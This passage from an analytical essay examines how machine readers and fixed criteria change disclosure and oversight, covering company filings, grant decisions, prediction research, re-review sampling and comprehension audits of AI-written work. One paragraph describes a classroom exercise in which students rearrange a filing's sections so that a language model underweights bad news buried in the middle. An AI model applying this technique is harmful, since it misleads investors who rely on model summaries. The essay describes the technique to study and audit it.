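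Companies had fewer disasters to report as the financial crisis receded, but the result held after the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. Companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed similar trends before 2011, though that cutoff is slightly imprecise because the list had been available online since 2009. Differences between companies also fit the explanation. Companies that were about to raise money avoided the listed words more, and those at high risk of lawsuits avoided them less, presumably because misleading investors could cost them more.

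Avoiding listed words wouldn't work against a program that evaluates whole sentences. Google released such a program, BERT, in 2018. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more shareholders equipped to use AI then reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated as negative, relative to other companies. This test covers only 2016 to 2019 and measures machine readership less directly, because the data on downloads had ended. Still, it suggests that companies kept adapting when the software improved.

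Companies could write in ordinary English, with no form to fill in and no limits on vocabulary, but they still adapted their writing to the software because it influenced investors' decisions. This is the best evidence that pressure to fit fixed fields can be replaced by pressure to use favoured phrasing. Households applying for grants, or the charities that help them, may similarly learn which phrases go with approval if a model reviews the applications, even if it can read every kind of letter.

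The study shows a change in records, though, not in an oversight criterion. The SEC didn't change what companies had to disclose, and a company that avoids the word "restatement" must still report the corrected figures. The wording may have become a poorer guide to how companies were doing. Cao and colleagues found that tone measured with the 2011 list predicted share returns less well after the list was published, but useful signals often weaken once traders learn of them. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the listed words became less negative over time. A reader who kept using the same list could therefore end up applying a different test.

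### Writing for language models

Companies now have stronger reasons to think about how language models read their reports. PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) reports that 62% of investors use AI to analyse filings and earnings-call transcripts. The Toronto Stock Exchange, whose group also distributes press releases, tells companies that the way they write their releases "will determine how AI describes your company tomorrow".

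Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that some companies draft filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. The article's clearest evidence is a classroom exercise by Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago. Students rearrange the sections of a filing, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from a model. This works because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the effect. The exercise shows that companies could do this, but not how many do.

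Format also still affects which sources a model uses. USTP's *Study*, which an Austrian university carried out with an industry partner, analysed more than 24,000 sources behind answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Company reports published as web pages had a threefold advantage in how often they appeared. The problem arose in the search step, because a model can't weigh a report that search doesn't return.

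Recent changes in wording may not be attempts to please a machine reader. *More Than Human* looked for AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that it had become widespread and was more positive than other language. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used it less. A report may therefore sound cheerful because a model helped write it. AI scribes now draft medical notes, so their wording may change for the same reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare companies that use the same writing tools but have different readers.

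Companies can also respond by saying less. The theoretical model in Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that firms will withhold more information when readers use generative AI. If the AI sometimes invents facts, readers find it harder to tell when a company has withheld something. They also give less weight to what they are told, so a company gains less from disclosing moderately good news. More capable models that rarely invent facts would weaken both effects.

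People's beliefs about a reviewer can matter as much as its actual preferences. The University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which compared how people presented themselves in job applications when they expected a person or an AI to assess them. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), those who expected an AI tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believed AI assessors favor these traits. An employer could therefore train away all of a model's biases and still receive distorted applications, unless applicants knew about the change and believed it.

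### Criteria that are easy to score

Even a model that accepts any kind of text usually has to return its decision in a fixed form. Palla and colleagues restricted GPT-4o-mini to their list of labels, and Soumik's judges had to answer A, B or tie. Human reviewers often choose from a fixed list too. An organisation also has to find out whether the model decides well, and Palla and colleagues note that this often means comparing its decisions with labels from people. This comparison is easiest when people agree on the right label.

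Suppose the grants agency tests two prompts for a language model on 500 old applications. Two caseworkers agree on 440 of them, so the agency uses those as its test and sets aside the other 60. When asked whether the household is in hardship now, the model matches the caseworkers on 396 applications, or 90%. When asked whether the household's regular bills exceed its current income, it matches them on 409, or 93%. The agency chooses the second prompt because it scored better. But the 60 disputed applications, where judgement mattered most, had no influence on the choice. They may include families who can pay their regular bills but have just had to replace a broken boiler.

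The model could have read about the boiler in either case. The agency's way of testing the model narrowed the criterion, and this would be drift if nobody in charge had compared the two questions on their merits. Peterson's argument about models' uncertain outputs supports a similar conclusion.

Many tests of model judges have the same bias towards clear answers. Soumik built pairs whose correct verdict was known in advance, and also used a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better. Researchers choose such cases with good reason, since they can't count mistakes without knowing the right answer. But a developer who trains a model on them may get one that is excellent at settled questions but hasn't been tested on disputed ones.

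There is much less evidence for this kind of pressure than for changes in phrasing. The way people build tests makes it plausible, but none of these studies follows an organisation that replaced a criterion because the new one was easier to score. As a partial remedy, Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a library of difficult real cases, such as satire and regional references, to see where a prompt fails. The grants agency could put its 60 disputed applications in such a library. It still couldn't score the model as right or wrong on them, but caseworkers could read the model's reasons and see which families each prompt would turn away.

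## When machine-legible criteria are an improvement, and how to check

The two caseworkers' disagreement on 60 of 500 grant applications is also an argument against leaving the decision to caseworkers. In about one case in eight, a household's grant depended on which caseworker handled its application. A program that compares last year's income with a limit may apply a worse criterion, but it produces the same result for every household with the same income.

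### What fixed criteria offer

Fixed criteria can, as their advocates claim, make decisions more consistent across similar cases, easier to predict and contest, and less open to prejudice. They can also allow an organisation to check more cases, but adopting them doesn't guarantee any of these benefits.

A program treats two cases alike if their records are alike, even if the people are in different situations. Robodebt's averages, for example, couldn't distinguish a steady earner from someone who had lost their job halfway through the year. Consistency is therefore most valuable when the records include the relevant differences between people.

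In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. A haulier can look up a lorry's registration date before buying it, but can only guess whether an official would grant a waiver. However, a criterion that suits a machine may still be unpredictable for the people it affects. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. Denmark settled the rules of its early pension in advance, but in so much detail that even the authority paying it misread them. Fannie Mae's software also applies fixed criteria, yet borrowers can't work out the result for themselves.

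An applicant who knows the formula can point out a wrong figure or an arithmetic error, which is harder to do with an official's overall impression. But an applicant who accepts the figures and objects to the formula has to persuade whoever writes the rules.

In *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss prejudice in a welfare office where a few officials award benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter, a historian of science, thinks such officials may favour people close to them, even without meaning any harm, and that this is especially bad for anyone they see as different. The gap between white and minority applicants in the Boston mortgage study suggests that the worry is realistic. A formula can disadvantage a group too, but researchers can check for this by running it on thousands of past cases, which they can't do with an official's intuition.

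Automation can make it possible to check far more cases, as Denmark's cameras and FedRAMP's automated checks show. But checking every case quickly is better than examining a few carefully only if the quick check tests nearly the same thing as the careful one.

### Why officials under suspicion choose rules

Organisations also adopt fixed criteria for a reason unrelated to software. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues that experts and officials give up discretion when outsiders don't trust their judgement. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) uses income tax as an example. If the law required only that people pay a fair share, they would plead hardship or point to the good they had done in other ways. Expert assessors might set fairer amounts than the tax code does, but the amounts would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect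 the assessors of abusing their power.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. For a long time it worked within a patronage system. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, so they rarely looked closely at its calculations. In 1936 a new law allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which didn't want public competition, then sent experts to hearings to attack its figures. They seldom stopped a project, but the Corps had to explain how it had estimated things like future freight traffic.

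The Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams, caused even more trouble. It and the Corps both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the project to the Corps if flood control would bring more benefit, and to the Bureau if irrigation would. The agencies measured benefits differently, so they reached contradictory answers and fought for more than a decade. Officials eventually concluded that only a uniform method could prevent such disputes.

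A uniform method settles whose calculation to use, but it can still give the wrong answer. Leaders of the American accounting profession raised this objection in the 1920s and 1930s, arguing that standard figures often mislead investors and that the public needed professional judgement. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

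The rules didn't remove all judgement either. *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's book, describes how the Corps mixed objective and subjective methods because it had to look scientifically impartial while respecting the habits of Congress.

This history shows why software shouldn't be blamed for every fixed criterion. An agency accused of favouritism may want an income limit whether or not a computer applies it, and in that case the procedure wasn't reshaped to fit the software. The history also shows that a criterion may be easy to defend or accurate without being both.

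### Formulas against experts

The best evidence on accuracy comes from research on prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises 136 studies that compared experts with formulas or other mechanical methods on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and business failures. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and they were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

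In their full analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more. Experience and training made little difference. The 8 studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field where experts do better.

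Some of the winning formulas were very simple. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess just counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Prison psychiatrists predicted successes slightly better than this count did, but they were much worse at predicting failures and left many cases undecided.

A formula doesn't always need machine-legible evidence. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a scale combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them quite impressionistic. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists for 52%. An organisation can therefore let people judge the parts of a case and use a formula only to combine their judgements. This fits the record of automated underwriting, where the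 scorecard weighted the facts in a file better than underwriters did.

These results have limits when applied to oversight. The researchers could score each prediction because the outcome later became known, which isn't possible in content moderation. They also tested each formula against the outcome it was supposed to predict, so their results don't justify using a proxy chosen because it was already in a register, as Robodebt's average was. And Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. This kept the comparison fair, but in a real review, a reviewer often does best to put a puzzling file aside and find out more.

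### What discretion adds

Designers can only allow for facts they expect. The guesthouse formula had no field for a locked kitchen, but an inspector who finds the kitchen locked can act on it. An official can also make an exception for one applicant without abolishing the deadline, for instance by accepting a late form from someone who was in hospital.

A person can give reasons for a decision and revise them. If a caseworker refuses a grant because of a family's savings, the parents can explain that they are holding the money for a relative, and the caseworker can reconsider. A program that compares savings with a limit would need a new rule to handle this case, or at least a field for money that belongs to somebody else.

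Even so, the reasons people give aren't always their real ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, their multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, that reviewers can miss a system's errors and add errors and biases of their own.

Florin and Porter allow for a compromise in which professionals temper the rules with discretion. Grove and Meehl doubt that professionals can simply use both methods, because somebody still has to decide how to combine the facts in each case. One answer is to let caseworkers overrule the formula only when they can name a relevant fact that it doesn't use. The agency could then follow up those cases to see whether the caseworkers were right. If they mostly were, the fact they keep naming may belong in the formula.

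### When a fixed criterion is worth having

According to Kaplow, rules usually cost more to write than standards, but standards cost more to apply. A rule is therefore most attractive when the same kind of case comes up often. Adding the cost of wrong decisions to this argument gives a rough test. A fixed criterion is cheaper overall if

*n* × (*s* − *e* × *c* × (1 − *a*)) > *F*

where *n* is the number of cases, *s* the saving in each case from not needing a person's judgement, and *F* the extra cost of writing the rule. The letter *e* stands for the extra share of cases that the rule gets wrong, *c* for the cost of each wrong decision, and *a* for the share of those decisions that appeals put right.

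Suppose the rule costs an extra $180,000 to write and saves $45 a case. The table ignores the cost of running the appeals.

| Extra wrong decisions | Cost of each | Put right on appeal | Cases needed before the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4,000 |
| 2% | $1,000 | None | 7,200 |
| 2% | $3,000 | None | Never cheaper |
| 2% | $3,000 | Half | 12,000 |

In the third row, mistakes cost an average of $60 a case, more than the $45 saved, so handling more cases increases the loss. Appeals that correct half the mistakes make the rule worthwhile again for a large agency. A closer proxy that halved the mistakes would have the same effect.

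If the formula is more accurate than the people it replaces, as in Freddie Mac's test, *e* is negative and the rule is better on both counts. Discretion is better when cases are rare, when mistakes are serious and irreversible, and when the only available proxy is poor. Laws often combine the two, with a fixed rule for most cases and a waiver for the rest.

The calculation leaves out who is harmed. If the extra 2% are all people who have just lost their jobs, a low average doesn't help them, and the agency may decide that the saving isn't worth it. The calculation also requires a value for *e*, which most organisations don't know when they adopt a criterion, so they need a way to find it out afterwards.

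### Reasons, leftovers and appeals

Bowker and Star close their book with advice for people who design classifications, writing that "the only good classification is a living classification." They recommend keeping categories flexible, preserving visible traces of how the categories came about, and regularly reviewing whatever ends up under "other". They also advise leaving some ambiguity where people need it to get their work done.

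For a review procedure, keeping traces means recording the old criterion, the new one, the reason for the change, who approved it, and which cases they expected to be decided differently. Denmark's ministry published much of this information about its low-emission zones, and hauliers used it to object before the second bill passed. But a record only helps if somebody with power acts on it, and for years nobody with power acted on the warnings about Robodebt. The evidence for this safeguard comes from cases like these, and nobody appears to have compared agencies that keep such records with similar agencies that don't.

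An agency can also give reviewers a "does not fit" option, count how often reviewers choose it, and require a sentence of explanation each time. Busy reviewers may pick a named category instead, so the agency should also look at some cases in those categories, particularly the one used most often.

Appeals can correct individual decisions, provided the person hearing them applies the original criterion. In the grants example, someone who only checks that the program read last year's income correctly will uphold every wrong refusal. Appeals work best when they are cheap and quick and the applicant has a lot at stake. A capable appeal body can also correct an agency's reading of the rules, as Denmark's national board did with the pension authority. But the number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes, as with Content ID, and people who wrongly receive a grant have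 no reason to appeal.

### What a random sample can show

In a blind re-review, a second person applies the original criterion to a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. This can uncover mistakes that nobody complained about, as when federal reviewers recoded Medicare patients' charts. Independent review can be revealing even without a random sample, as with the state comptroller's check on New York's hiring law.

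Suppose the second reviewer disagrees with the program on 10 of 200 cases. The estimated disagreement rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9%. For an agency that decides 20,000 cases a year, that is about 540 to 1,800 cases. With 40 disagreements in 800 cases, the interval would shrink to between 3.7% and 6.7%, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many reviews. Even if the reviewer found no disagreements in 200 cases, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, or 300 cases a year.

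Some of those disagreements will be ordinary inconsistency between reviewers, which the agency has to measure separately. The overall disagreement rate can also hide errors in a small group. If 2% of applicants have just lost their jobs, a sample of 200 will contain about four of them. The program could get all four wrong, and the overall rate might still be only 2%. An agency that suspects this problem should draw an extra sample from the group and report it separately, so that the added cases don't distort the overall estimate.

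Re-review also needs evidence that bears on the original criterion. A reviewer who sees only exit widths from a tablet has to visit the guesthouse to discover the locked kitchen. Someone also has to remember how to judge a case by the original criterion, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Regular re-review gives at least a few staff some practice.

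Blind re-review has the best evidence of these safeguards, because it can measure how many decisions a new criterion has changed, but it can't show which criterion is better.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

A sample of decisions doesn't show whether the people in charge understand the criterion they are using. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test this at companies that develop advanced AI, where AI systems now write most of the code. Independent auditors would pick an experiment or a software change, study the code and records, and call in the people responsible at short notice.

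The meeting would resemble an oral exam. Staff would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use software to find documents but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one person on the team would have to give an adequate explanation, though nobody would have to explain a model's behaviour better than the field can.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to hold back anything that depends on the work until the team had closed the gap in its understanding. Staff could appeal to a review board, which would rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because staff could cram for a second one. The results would not count against individuals in performance reviews.

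Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits a company would need. If teams would fail a share *p* of audits, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one failure takes far fewer audits than estimating how common failures are. When failures are rare, auditors would have to check cases with warning signs as well as a random sample. The proposal recommends doing both and reporting the results separately.

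No company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading needs work. They point to a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and deferred less to automation. This result makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't show that auditors could tell real understanding from good preparation. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might also be lenient.

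The idea could be useful well beyond AI companies because it tests something close to the definition of drift. An auditor could ask the head of the grants agency why the program uses last year's income and which families that criterion turns away. An agency head who can't answer probably didn't choose the criterion on its merits.

Gaube and colleagues start earlier, by specifying the overseers' job. Organisations use their template to write down the purpose of the oversight, its goals and measurable outcomes, who does it and with what skills and authority, when they should step in, and how they record their reasons. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template helps people raise useful questions, but the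 researchers didn't measure whether decisions improved.

### When a safeguard becomes a number

A safeguard can itself be reduced to whatever is easiest to count. Staff can paste last year's answers into an oversight template, and a manager who counts completed templates won't notice. Reviewers who are given a target for keeping the "does not fit" category small learn not to use it. Gaube and colleagues fear that oversight can become symbolic in this way, and note that legal requirements for human oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria.

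Bodkin and colleagues' study of public AI software projects from 224 organisations shows how a simple count, such as the share of code changes reviewed, can mislead. Among changes with no detected use of AI and not from bulk-submitting accounts, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over the same period, the number of comments reviewers made per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its earlier level.

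Comments are an imperfect measure too, since some long changes need little discussion. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such figures to decide where to look, not as a pass mark.

A more direct test is to give the reviewers cases with known answers. The grants agency could ask a panel to find 20 wrongly refused applications, slip them into the re-review sample, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18, the agency can put some trust in the disagreement rate they report, but if they catch only 9, the true rate is probably much higher. The agency would have to keep changing the planted cases, just as an assessor has to keep changing secret attacks on an AI system.
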